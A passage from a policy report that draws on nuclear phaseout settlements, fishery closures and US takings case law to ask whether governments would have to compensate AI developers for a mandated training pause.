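In 2011, parliament's research service advised that operators could seek damages if the orders were unlawful, but that they would first have to challenge the orders in court (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages 2011). EnBW had not done so, and a court in Bonn dismissed its claim in April 2016 (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). E.ON lost a similar case that July, though it could still appeal (Schlandt 2016). The failure to sue in 2011 very likely counted against both companies.

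RWE had met the condition and had two court decisions on its side, but it never collected damages either. *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an* (Vogt and Heil, 2016) reports that on 9 December 2016, three days after the constitutional judgment, the operators told parliament they would withdraw their suits over the moratorium and over nuclear waste. Clean Energy Wire's *Utilities relinquish compensation claims* cites a *Spiegel* report that they dropped about 20 lawsuits and gave up between €600 million and €800 million. In return the government limited their future liability for phaseout costs, and they agreed to pay it a lump sum of €23 billion, mainly for waste.

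So no operator was paid for the three months, although the claims had some value in bargaining. We cannot tell how much, because nobody published a price for each part of the deal.

The requirement to sue first is awkward for anyone designing a standby pause. RWE preserved its claim by going to court, while EnBW probably lost its claim by complying without suing. A government that wants AI developers to stop quickly and argue later would have to let them comply without losing their right to be paid.

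### How much the earlier promises were worth

The closures took effect at once, but the operators waited ten years to learn how much compensation they would get. RWE (2021) welcomed the settlement as a comprehensive solution "after 10 years". No plant reopened during the delay, because the constitutional court left the closing dates in force even where it found the law unfair. A government can therefore stop something dangerous first and work out the compensation afterwards. Large utilities with other businesses could wait that long, but a frontier AI developer that depends on new money from investors might not last a year.

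The operators complied in 2011 without any offer of money, as the airlines later did with the 737 MAX. They also accepted the policy itself to a surprising degree. After the 2016 judgment, RWE wrote in *German Federal Constitutional Court rules parts of 13th amendment* (2016) that the operators had never questioned whether the phaseout should happen, only how.

The reason may lie in the 2002 deal, which allowed the operators about 262 plant-years of further production. In 2021 the government paid €2.43 billion, mostly for the loss of about 74 TWh, less than 3% of the production the deal allowed. Most of the compensation for Germany's nuclear phaseout was therefore permission to keep operating for a time, which parliament granted in advance at no cost to the taxpayer.

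No government has asked an AI developer to give up a right in return for a guaranteed period of operation. Under the German court's reasoning, a developer could point only to investments it had made in reliance on a particular law, and a minister's speech in favour of AI would not count. This reasoning might not fully apply to AI, because the operators in 2011 had already lost the right to run their plants indefinitely. A court might be more generous to an industry that was stopped without any earlier agreement, and the 2002 parliament believed that the phaseout would be disproportionate without the allowances.

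Extra operating time is also harder to offer as compensation when the danger is urgent. Germany could let its reactors run for years because it judged the risk tolerable in the meantime. A government that halted AI training because the next model might be catastrophic could not compensate developers by letting them train that model for a few more years.

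## What did aid to fishers achieve when fisheries were closed?

Canada supported its cod fishers for six years after it closed their fishery in 1992. It had planned to support them for two. The money gave tens of thousands of people an income, but did much less to shrink an industry that had too many boats for the fish, which was its other purpose. The people who lost most had no purchase contract like Boeing's customers and no constitutional claim like RWE's, so they depended on what the federal government chose to pay. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless stated otherwise.)

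### The closure of July 1992

Northern cod live off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for Parliament, put the fishery's value in 1991 at over $700 million, with some 31,000 jobs depending on it directly or indirectly. Thirty years earlier the fish old enough to spawn had weighed about 1.6 million tonnes, but by 1992 scientists estimated that at most 110,000 tonnes were left. On 2 July that year John Crosbie, the fisheries minister, closed the fishery until the spring of 1994.

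Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, offered fishers and plant workers $225 a week for ten weeks if they had used up their unemployment insurance or had worked too few weeks to qualify for it. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992), he accepted a "moral obligation to treat fairly" people who had lost their income through no fault of their own.

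A reporter recalls in the Newfoundland Herald's *Northern Cod Moratorium* that fishermen tried to batter their way into the news conference at a St. John's hotel where Crosbie made the announcement, and that he left under police escort. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* describes the protesters as opponents of the ban, but the fishers' union blames the $225, which it says was potentially half of what people would have drawn in unemployment insurance (FFAW's *Rising from the Ashes* (2021)). Both explanations are probably right. Protesters had already confronted Crosbie in the village of Bay Bulls a day earlier, before he had announced any payment.

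A fuller programme followed on 17 July. The protest at the hotel probably brought it forward, and perhaps made it more generous, but probably wasn't the reason for it, since Crosbie had said on 2 July that a comprehensive plan would follow within ten weeks. Earle McCurdy of the union later wrote that he had never seen a more effective protest.

### What the first programme paid for

The Northern Cod Adjustment and Recovery Program (NCARP) paid between $225 and $406 a week, depending on a person's average unemployment benefit over the previous three years. About 28,000 fishers and plant workers were eligible, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Major Milestones*.

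Recipients had until 31 December 1992 to choose between training in fishing skills, training for other work, and giving up a fishing licence for a payment. Those over 50 could also choose early retirement. Anyone who chose none of these options would drop to $225 a week for the rest of the closure, a loss of $181 a week for someone on the top rate.

Boat owners got a little more, through a $15 million scheme that helped them with storage, berths, insurance and maintenance, costs similar to the paint maker's upkeep. In its *Report to Parliament by the Minister of Fisheries and Oceans* (1994), Fisheries and Oceans Canada expected the scheme to reach more than 4,000 owners, an average of less than $3,750 each. The first package did nothing about the loans many owners had taken out to prepare their boats for the summer.

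Unlike Boeing, Canada put workers first. It paid people's incomes and left the province to take the lead on helping fish plant operators.

The Canadian government had an income programme within about two weeks of the closure, whereas Germany's nuclear operators waited ten years for a settlement. But acting this quickly weakened parliamentary oversight. In 1994 the House of Commons public accounts committee found that NCARP had not fully met the need for Parliament to scrutinise and approve spending, according to a speech on openparliament.ca.

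### How the second programme ran out of money

The stock kept shrinking after the closure. In December 1993 the government extended the closure indefinitely and suspended the other major cod fisheries. In May 1994 it replaced NCARP with The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), a five-year programme with a fixed budget of $1.9 billion. TAGS covered cod and the other bottom-dwelling species known as groundfish.

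TAGS paid $211 to $382 a week, 6% less than NCARP. In return, each person had to be "active", which meant seeing a counsellor, drawing up a plan, and then studying, joining an environmental project, starting a business or moving to where there was work. According to Human Resources Development Canada's *TAGS/HRDC Program Description*, part of the government's own evaluation, 36% of the original budget was for income support, 39% for these activities and 15% for reducing the fleet.

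By 1997 income support was taking 76% of the money. Officials had forecast 26,500 participants, but about 40,000 qualified. They had also assumed that a tenth would leave each year, but 0.5% left in nearly three years, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Human Resources Development Canada*, a chapter of his 1997 report to Parliament.

Staying on TAGS made sense for a typical participant, because it paid regularly all year and the alternative was seasonal work in a place with few jobs. Median income in 1995, the first full year of TAGS, was $14,721, against $14,668 a year in 1988 to 1991. Prices had risen by then, but people have little reason to leave a scheme that roughly replaces what they earned before. Participants also hoped the government would pick them to fish in the smaller future industry. Officials had meant to name the chosen fishers by June 1994, but they were still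 revising the list in December 1996.

To keep paying incomes, the government took money from the rest of the aid programme. In 1995 it dropped the general requirement that recipients take part in activities such as training. Until then the rule had varied with where people lived, and Nova Scotia had cut off some who refused to take part. Some counsellors felt betrayed by the change because they had spent a year telling clients that they had to train. The government ended the training programmes in August 1996.

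The training also had problems. Witnesses told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, which toured 15 communities in late 1997, that nobody needed "legions of carpenters, heavy equipment operators, and hair dressers". Some said that reluctant older fishers were taking college places that school leavers wanted.

### Errors in deciding who qualified

The auditors' chapter on TAGS reports many administrative errors but does not describe fraud. In 29% of the 12,214 files reviewed, officials had miscalculated how long the person could claim aid. The government did not ask for overpayments back, and gave the people it had overpaid eight more weeks of payments.

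Much of the trouble came from using records made for other purposes. The fisheries department kept no catch records for boats under 35 feet in Newfoundland, so it could not easily check who had fished for cod. Plant workers qualified if groundfish made up at least 25% of their plant's business, whatever their own jobs were. One company with two nearby plants happened to process all its groundfish in one of them, so only workers at that plant got TAGS aid, although the collapse had hurt workers at both.

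Employment records also showed the auditors that most of the participants they examined had been laid off at the same time every year for four or five years. Some of the losses TAGS covered therefore came from ordinary seasonal layoffs. A scheme for AI companies would face similar questions, such as whether a halt had delayed a product or the product would have been late anyway.

### What the licence buyouts bought

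A buyout pays a fisher to give up a licence for good. Under NCARP the government retired 876 groundfish licences for $24.8 million, about $28,000 each. Under TAGS it retired 478 for $59.7 million, about $125,000 each, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, another chapter of the 1997 report.

Part of the difference is due to TAGS itself. Fishers who sold their licences also gave up years of income support, and they wanted to be compensated for that. About 38% of the cost of the TAGS buyouts went on cancelling these future benefits. Without that share, the price was still about $77,000 a licence. TAGS also made the early retirement scheme less attractive, since fishers could stay on TAGS for similar money and keep their licences. Only 333 fishers took early retirement, and 67 of them held groundfish licences.

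The government ran the buyouts as auctions, won by the lowest bids per unit of past catch. This should have removed the most fishing power for the money. But the Treasury Board, which controls federal spending, capped the bids, excluded vessels over 100 feet, and required that three-quarters of the winners come from boats under 35 feet. These conditions spread the buyouts more evenly across the fleet but made the boats with the biggest catches less likely to leave. Witnesses also complained that departing fishers passed their boats, gear and other licences on to those who stayed.

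The number of groundfish licences fell from 17,193 in 1993 to 13,061 in 1997, a drop of about 24%. The target was at least 50%. TAGS buyouts and early retirements accounted for only 545 of the licences lost. The auditors concluded that significant overcapacity remained, partly because the fishers who stayed included those who had historically caught most of the fish.

Larger offshore companies cut their fleets without a buyout. Each held a tradable share of the total catch and kept it while the fishery was closed, so a company could scrap a ship without losing its right to fish later. That right is a form of non-cash aid, and it seems to have worked better than cash, although a few companies with many ships can reorganise more easily than thousands of families with one boat each.

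Income support also kept people in the industry, waiting for the fish to return. This was a problem in the cod fishery, which already had too many boats. In a short AI pause, a government might want to keep research teams together so that work could resume, but in a long one, paying to keep them together would maintain the pressure to restart.

### Why fishers called the money compensation

Witnesses argued before the committee that the federal government had taken charge of the fishery and failed to manage it, so TAGS was compensation for that failure, not social assistance.

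There was evidence that the government was partly to blame. In January 1989 federal scientists suggested that meeting the government's own fishing target would require cutting the catch limit to 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000. In March 1990 an independent panel called for an immediate reduction in fishing, but the minister refused a further cut that year because of the hardship it would cause. Inshore fishers had noticed smaller catches and smaller fish since the early 1980s. In 1992, however, the government attributed the decline mainly to "ecological factors", and its scientists could not identify a single main cause. Cold water and foreign fleets may both have contributed. Crosbie's statement accepted a moral obligation without admitting fault.

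Whether aid is called welfare or compensation matters because it affects the terms. A government can reasonably make welfare depend on need and on looking for work. If it owes someone money for damage it has done, it is harder to justify taking that money back when the person finds a job. TAGS took back every dollar of benefit once a recipient's total income passed $26,000 in a year. Ordinary unemployment claimants could reach $39,000 before losing any benefit, and then lost only 30 cents on the dollar. Boat owners could deduct only 25% of the value of their catch as expenses, even when they had spent far more, so some were worse off if they fished for other species. The committee heard that fish went uncaught as a result.

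So the payments did not make the government's handling of the fishery legitimate in the eyes of the people who received them. Many accepted that the cod had gone. John Boland, who worked for the union at the time, says that "the fishery was already dead" and Crosbie only confirmed it. What they resented was the authority that had closed it, and the way it treated other people. One witness described standing on shore, unable to catch supper, while foreign ships took cod within sight. (The people who came to the hearings were probably angrier than those who stayed at home.)

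The payments also became part of a bargain. Several witnesses said they would fish again once the money stopped. One said that "in our eyes the moratorium is over, and we are going fishing", and audiences cheered. The mayor of Bonavista, himself a fisherman, said in the Bangor Daily News that people would be enforcing their rights, not committing civil disobedience. When a government pays for compliance, people may treat the rule as lapsed once the payments stop.

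### A two-year closure that lasted thirty-two

The government had sent TAGS recipients letters stating how long they would be eligible, and for many the date was 8 May 1999. Some used the letter as collateral for a bank loan. But the programme's budget was fixed and would not last until then, so payments were due to end in August 1998, nine months early. In June 1998 the government announced another programme, which included $180 million for a final lump sum to TAGS clients in place of the last year's payments. Split equally among the roughly 21,700 people whose eligibility ran to 1999, this would be about $8,300 each. Recipients were therefore offered some compensation for the lost payments, but in 1997 they could not have known how much it would be.

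| Aid | When | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments and NCARP | July 1992 to May 1994 | $187.6 million spent by March 1993, with more to follow |
| Atlantic Groundfish Adjustment Program, for people affected by cuts to other stocks | April 1993 to May 1994 | $191 million |
| TAGS | May 1994 to August 1998 | $1.9 billion |
| Canadian Fisheries Adjustment and Recovery Plan | Five years from 1998 | $730 million |
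| Aid for a further closure | 2003 | $77 million |

Aid from 1992 to 2001 totalled $3.9 billion, including development aid and earlier programmes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A Recent Account of Canada's Atlantic Cod Fishery*. In 1998 the minister said fishers had a last chance to leave the fishery with government help, but more help followed five years later.

The government allowed a small northern cod fishery in 1999 and closed it again in April 2003. It later allowed a limited fishery for local boats but kept the moratorium until June 2024, when it set a commercial catch limit of 18,000 tonnes for the year. The limit in early 1992, a few months before the closure, had been 120,000 tonnes.

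By then crab and shrimp had largely replaced cod. Fish landings in the province were worth $277 million in 1990, nearly half of it from cod. In 1995 they were worth $321 million, with almost none from cod and $181 million from snow crab (Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium*). Permission to catch something else may have helped those who stayed in fishing more than the retraining. That permission helped plant workers much less. Their number fell from 25,160 in 1990 to 14,770 in 2001, and the province lost a tenth of its population in the decade after the closure.

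According to a tally given in the House of Commons, about 15,000 TAGS clients no longer fully depended on the programme, and some 10,000 of them had managed this on their own. The programme's training, subsidies and similar help accounted for about 3,400, early retirement for 1,100 and buyouts for 500. These figures are uncertain, because officials counted people as successes if they had drawn less than a quarter of their benefit over 12 weeks, and nobody checked how reliable that measure was.

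Denis Desautels, the Auditor General, criticised the programme for failing to restructure the industry, but he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (1997) that he had not concluded that income support was a mistake. That seems fair, since people who had lost their livelihoods needed money at once and got it.

### Did the money reduce illegal fishing?

Nobody seems to have measured whether aid made Newfoundland fishers more likely to obey the fishing ban. In March 1997 the government abandoned its evaluation of TAGS, the aid programme, and the questions the auditors quote from the evaluation plan were about whether people had found other work, not whether they had obeyed the ban. The fish stock's continued decline isn't good evidence of disobedience either, because scientists attributed it partly to harsh conditions at sea. The auditors also found that the fisheries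 department had moved enforcement effort away from groundfish, so a low number of recorded offences would have been weak evidence of compliance.

The closure did survive the end of TAGS, despite the threats. But the lump sums arrived at about the same time and a small fishery opened the next year, which makes it hard to say whether fishers would have carried on obeying for nothing. (Studies of livestock, coal and epidemics offer better evidence on compliance.)

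### Paying afterwards and paying beforehand

Canada decided on its aid as it closed the fishery, but the United States usually decides later. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, a state governor or a tribe can ask the Commerce Secretary to declare a fishery disaster. The Secretary compares the fishery's revenue with its average over the previous five years. A loss of more than 80% normally counts as a failure, a loss under 35% normally doesn't, and the Secretary judges the cases in between. Congress must then approve the money, and the state must agree to a spending plan before any of it reaches boat owners.

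In September 2012, when regulators were about to cut New England's cod quotas steeply, the Commerce Secretary declared a disaster. Congress didn't vote money until January 2014, when it approved US$75 million to share among several fishery disasters, and payments reached fishers later still. A law passed at the end of 2022 gives the Secretary 120 days to decide on a complete request, but Congress can still decline to fund relief. A fisher deciding whether to obey a closure this season therefore can't count on this kind of aid. It presumably survives because it costs taxpayers nothing until Congress chooses to pay.

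Brazil legislated its payment in advance. Since 1991, its *seguro-defeso* (closed-season insurance) has paid small-scale fishers while the government bans fishing for a species so that it can breed. A 2003 law sets the benefit at one minimum wage for each month of the closure. Fishers must be registered and make their living from fishing, and they lose the benefit if they break the closure. Because closures happen every year and last only a few months, fishers and the treasury know roughly what to expect.

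The main weakness has been the register. The number of recipients rose from a little over 100,000 in 2003 to more than half a million about a decade later, far faster than fishing can have grown, and federal auditors have repeatedly found ineligible people claiming the payment. Payments to people who never fished do not protect fish. Genuine fishers have often complained that the money comes late, sometimes after the season has reopened. There is little good evidence on whether the payment reduces illegal fishing, and the threat to cancel it can deter only those who think an inspector might catch them.

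In October 2015, with the budget under strain, the Brazilian government suspended ten closed seasons for up to 120 days, saying it needed to review the closures and the register. The suspension removed both the payments to fishers and the protection for the fish during those months. Congress voted that December to overturn it, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. The law had tied the payment to the closure so that fishers could afford to stop fishing, but this also meant that the government could save money by letting them fish.

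## When does the law oblige a government to pay for a halt?

Under US law, a government must pay if it seizes or occupies property or breaks a contract, but it rarely has to compensate a company that only has to stop work for a while. A halted American AI developer would therefore probably depend, as the cod fishers did, on what politicians chose to give it.

Its lawyers would still try, starting from the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Germany's constitutional court held that the state expropriates only if it acquires something, which defeated the nuclear operators' main claim. American courts, by contrast, have accepted since 1922 that a regulation can go far enough to be a taking even when the government acquires nothing.

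### The Penn Central factors

Judges usually use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether a regulation goes so far that the government must pay. The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of the station. The city had made the station a protected landmark and refused permission. The Supreme Court held that the city owed them nothing.

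The justices considered the economic impact on the owners, who could still run the station and rent out space in it. They asked how far the rule upset "investment-backed expectations", meaning plans on which an owner had reasonably spent money. They also considered the character of the government's action, since an owner has a better claim if officials physically enter the property than if they apply a general rule for the common good. New York had let the owners transfer their unused building rights to nearby sites, and the Court counted this non-cash relief in the city's favour.

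A firm's claim over a temporary halt is usually weak on economic impact. The paint maker lost 84 in a six-month halt. If its factory would otherwise have earned 10 a month for 20 years, or 2,400 in all, the halt cost it 3.5% of that (ignoring interest). Courts have refused to compensate much larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard, although the owner said this would cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. The test also gives little weight to how much cash a firm has. The paint maker with 12 in the bank would be bankrupt after three months, but a judge would mainly consider how much its property was still worth.

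The other two factors depend more on the details. A firm in a trade that regulators often interrupt will struggle to argue that it didn't expect an interruption, and a safety rule that covers a whole industry looks less like a seizure than an order against one company does. Judges have no formula for weighing the factors, so the results are hard to predict.

### Gold mines and lakeside lots

Two of the Supreme Court's cases are close to an AI pause, and in both the halt lasted about 32 months.

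In October 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, ordered all but the smallest gold mines to close. Copper mines were short of skilled workers, and the Board hoped that gold miners would move to them. Owners could do only the work needed to keep their mines safe and in repair. The Board lifted the order in June 1945, by which time disappointingly few miners had moved to copper.

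In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had ordered to close during World War II. The Board had never taken possession of the mines, made the owners sell their equipment or drafted the miners. The majority regarded the owners' losses as a side effect of a reasonable wartime regulation.

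Justice Harlan disagreed. He wrote that no other order in the Second World War had expressly required a lawful, productive industry to shut down, and that the government had got all it wanted from the mines, which was for them to stand idle. He did not think the owners' right to payment should depend on whether officials had planted an American flag on the site. The government had flown the flag over coal mines it seized in 1943 to avert a strike, and the Court had made it pay. The distinction between seizing a business and closing it is odd, but it would matter for AI. A government that took over a data centre to run its own work there would very likely owe money, while one that ordered the same data centre to stand idle might not.

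The owners also struggled to prove their losses. The government had already cut gold mines off from new machinery and supplies, and a lower court dismissed three companies' claims because they could not show that they would have kept mining without the order. A developer that was already short of chips or money for its next model would have the same trouble. Members of Congress had introduced bills to compensate the owners since 1945, but the only one that passed, in 1952, just let them file late claims.

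The other halt was at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where construction was making the clear water cloudy. A planning agency banned nearly all building on sensitive land from August 1981 to April 1984 while it wrote a regional plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, most of whom had bought the land to build a house. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), they argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the government must pay whenever it removes all economic use of land, however briefly. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court had found an automatic taking where a state law made two building plots worthless.

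Six justices rejected the argument. They read *Lucas* as covering only a permanent and total loss, and noted that it would not apply even to a 95% loss. They said that judges must look at the property as a whole, including its future, and that land recovers its value as soon as a ban ends.

They also worried that officials might rush their plans or stop using moratoria if they had to pay owners for every month of delay, and that owners would hurry to build before a plan was ready. This argument applies well to AI, because a government that paid by the month would be under pressure to end a pause before anyone understood the risk it was meant to address.

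The majority left open the possibility of payment in some cases. They said a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but left any fixed limit to legislatures. The owners had argued only for an automatic rule, not that they would win under the *Penn Central* factors. The trial judge had found that they would lose under those factors, partly because buyers in the area waited 25 years on average before building.

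Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, counted the halt as lasting nearly six years, because a court order blocking the agency's 1984 plan had kept the land idle until 1987. He pointed out that a government that leases land for a time has to pay rent, and he saw no practical difference, for the owner, between such a lease and a temporary ban on all use of the land.

The majority's point that land recovers its value after a temporary ban is much weaker for AI. A 32-month ban is about a tenth of the 25 years a Tahoe buyer typically waited, but more than half the life of a chip a company expects to use for five years. A model can lose its lead over competitors within months. This is probably a halted developer's best argument for compensation.

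### The pandemic eviction ban

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, stopped landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent, to slow the spread of covid-19. With extensions, the ban lasted nearly a year, until the Supreme Court blocked it, finding that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Landlords had already sued for compensation. A trial court dismissed their case, holding that the government owes compensation only for actions it has authorised.

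In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large money claims against the federal government, revived the suit by two votes to one. The majority held that the landlords could bring a takings claim even if the order was unlawful, because the CDC had acted in good faith and within its normal duties. It also held that the landlords had alleged a physical taking, because the order forced them to let people occupy their buildings without paying. It relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because California made farms admit union organisers for up to three hours a day. When the government causes a physical occupation, courts do not apply the *Penn Central* factors, and a short occupation only reduces the amount the government owes.

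The ruling allowed the landlords to continue their case but awarded them nothing. Other appeals courts have treated similar bans as ordinary regulation of landlords and tenants. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to Los Angeles's eviction ban, although Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to settle the disagreement among the appeals courts.

If *Darby* is right, landlords who had to wait for their rent have a stronger claim than mine owners who lost their whole business for nearly three years. An order to leave chips idle looks more like the gold mine order, while an order to let outsiders into a data centre and let them stay looks more like the eviction ban. The justices in *Cedar Point* said, though, that ordinary safety inspections attached to a licence would generally be allowed.

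*Darby* could also matter if a government halted AI development under an old law written for another purpose, and a court later struck the order down. RWE won such a ruling over its Biblis reactors but never collected damages. An American company in that position would have some chance of payment for the months it had obeyed the order, but only if it could show that the order amounted to a taking.

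### When the government had made a promise

An earlier government promise can let a firm win a compensation claim it would otherwise lose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause. Pesticide makers had to give the government confidential data to sell their products, and the government wanted to use that data to approve competitors' products (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). The Court held that this could be a taking, at least for data that companies had submitted while a law guaranteed its secrecy.

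A contract gives a company a stronger claim still, because the company does not have to show that anyone took its property. During the American savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators could not afford to close every failing bank, so they persuaded healthier banks to take them over. In return, regulators let the buyers count much of a failed bank's shortfall as capital and write it off over decades. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989. The change left some buyers with too little capital, and regulators seized two of the three banks whose case reached the Supreme Court.

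In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The government had argued that it could not sign away its power to change the law. Justice Souter's lead opinion answered that Congress remained free to change the rules, but the government had agreed to bear the banks' losses if it did, much as an insurer would. Glendale Federal, the bank that had survived, won about $909 million. After appeals, the award fell to about $381 million, which covered what the bank had lost by relying on the deal. The case ended 15 years after the law had changed.

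*Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) is even closer to a pause. In 1981 two oil companies paid the government $156 million for leases that gave them the right to look for oil off North Carolina, subject to official approval. In 1990 Congress barred the government from approving any drilling there for at least 13 months. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken the leases and had to return the $156 million. The companies might never have drilled, since they still needed other permits and the state objected, but the Court held that this did not matter because they had paid for a chance to go through the approval process in their contracts, which Congress had denied them.

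In both cases the companies had given something in return for the promise. No AI developer is known to have such a contract covering training. Many developers sell services to the federal government, but its ordinary purchasing contracts usually let it cancel at any time and pay only for work already done.

### xAI's claim against California

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has tried the Takings Clause against a much milder rule than a halt. A California law in force since January 2026 makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any model released since 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, and that publication would destroy the secret without compensation. The next day it published a summary of its own, which it said gave no secrets away.

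On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were unusual in any way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI could still win with better evidence. xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

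Lawyers who have written about the case expect similar claims against stricter laws. Musser thinks that as disclosure rules become more detailed, some will eventually reach real trade secrets, and he advises governments to let companies claim compensation through arbitration. The Supreme Court accepted an arbitration scheme in *Monsanto*, but in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have revealed tobacco companies' formulas and had no way to compensate them. A federal halt would already have some of this protection, because companies can sue the United States for just compensation, as the mine owners did.

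The commentators emphasise what a company could have expected when it invested. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that AI regulation was at an early stage when xAI built its datasets, so the company could not reasonably have assumed that no rules would follow. He expects laws aimed at catastrophic risks to be safer from challenge, because the public interest is stronger and they exempt trade secrets. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that applying AB2013 to models released before it passed could help xAI. Both points favour settling the rules for a standby pause early, since a developer that invests afterwards has less reason to be surprised by them.

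A halt would not reveal any firm's secrets, so most of xAI's argument would not apply to the halt itself. It could apply to the reports that authorities would need to check that every firm had stopped. Reporting only to a regulator would avoid most of the problem, provided the regulator kept the reports confidential.

### Which property a training pause would touch

In a training pause, a developer would keep its chips and could probably use them to serve customers, rent them out or sell them, so it would be hard to argue that they had become worthless. Even a ban on all use of the chips might not automatically count as a taking, because in *Lucas* the Court distinguished land from goods and equipment, whose owners should expect that a new rule might destroy their property's commercial value.

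Musser argues that copyright doesn't cover model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a mathematical process creates them and not a human author. In practice, he argues, they depend on trade secret law. A pause on training would leave existing weights secret and usable. A ban on running a finished model would remove nearly all of its value, which would give the developer a better claim to compensation than a pause would. A law that forced the developer to publish the weights would destroy the secret.

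Other trade secrets, such as training methods, would also survive a pause, but they might be worth less afterwards if foreign competitors had caught up.

Most of the money at stake would be expected profit, which the law protects least. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including ones that traders already owned, and said that lost future profits were a slender basis for a takings claim. The profit from a model that nobody has trained yet is more speculative than the profit those traders lost.

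A law could weaken these claims further by defining in advance what developers are entitled to do. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to state clearly what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins. Their concern was fair procedure, but the same clarity would help against a takings claim, because a developer that trained under a permit the government could suspend would have little basis for expecting to train without interruption. The government's lawyers might also strengthen their case by pointing out that more than a thousand of the developers' employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for the means to slow the industry down.

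A developer would have a stronger argument if the government singled it out, as with the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, especially if competitors with similar models could carry on. The government could reply that the danger was urgent. Musser notes that governments sometimes owe nothing for property they take in an emergency, but he is unsure whether courts would extend that rule to AI.

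Taking ownership of a company would be legally different from halting its work. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that this would plainly be a taking, and that the government should restrict dangerous uses of AI instead. Its author also opposes the plan on political grounds, but a court would probably agree that it is a taking.

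### What the EU can restrict

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission keep a model off the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which include all the frontier models. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't use it to halt training.

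The Act provides no compensation for a provider that has to withdraw a model. The provider could ask the EU's courts to cancel the decision, and could claim damages if the Commission had seriously broken the law. It would be much less likely to win damages if the decision was lawful. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation for the loss of possessions, but it also lets the law regulate how people use them. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that Scottish fish farmers had no right to payment for stock that the authorities had made them destroy to control disease.

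### Likely results for different AI halts

The table applies the US cases to halts that an AI developer might face. It is analysis, not settled law.

| Type of halt | Likely US result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on all frontier training for a few months | No payment | The developers keep their property and most of its value, and the rule covers all of them |
| The same pause for several years | Probably no payment, but less certain | Courts are more sceptical after a year, and chips lose value in the meantime |
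| Ban on running a finished model | Uncertain | The model loses nearly all its value, but the automatic rule may cover only land, and the government can cite safety |
| Order against one company while similar ones carry on | Uncertain, with a better claim than in a general pause | The company bears the burden alone, though a court might cancel the order instead of awarding money |
| Forced publication of weights or detailed training methods | Payment possible | Publication destroys a trade secret |
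| Government takeover of a data centre or of a company's shares | Payment | The government takes possession |
| Any halt, if a contract promised to cover the loss | Payment | The government owes damages if it breaks the contract |

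## Does compensation make people and firms comply, and does it make a halt accepted?

The law seldom requires a government to pay for a halt, so a government that pays usually hopes for something in return. It may hope that people will obey the order, or that they will report problems before there is any order, since the owner of a sick cow or a dangerous AI model is normally the first to know. Or it may hope that the people who lose money, and the voters who watch them lose it, will accept that the halt was right.

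A payment can get farmers to obey an order to kill their herds without getting them to report disease early. A farmer who obeys may have hidden the disease for a month beforehand. Researchers have studied obedience mostly by asking people what they would do, reporting by counting cases, and acceptance of a halt by counting votes and government promises.

### Staying at home with and without pay

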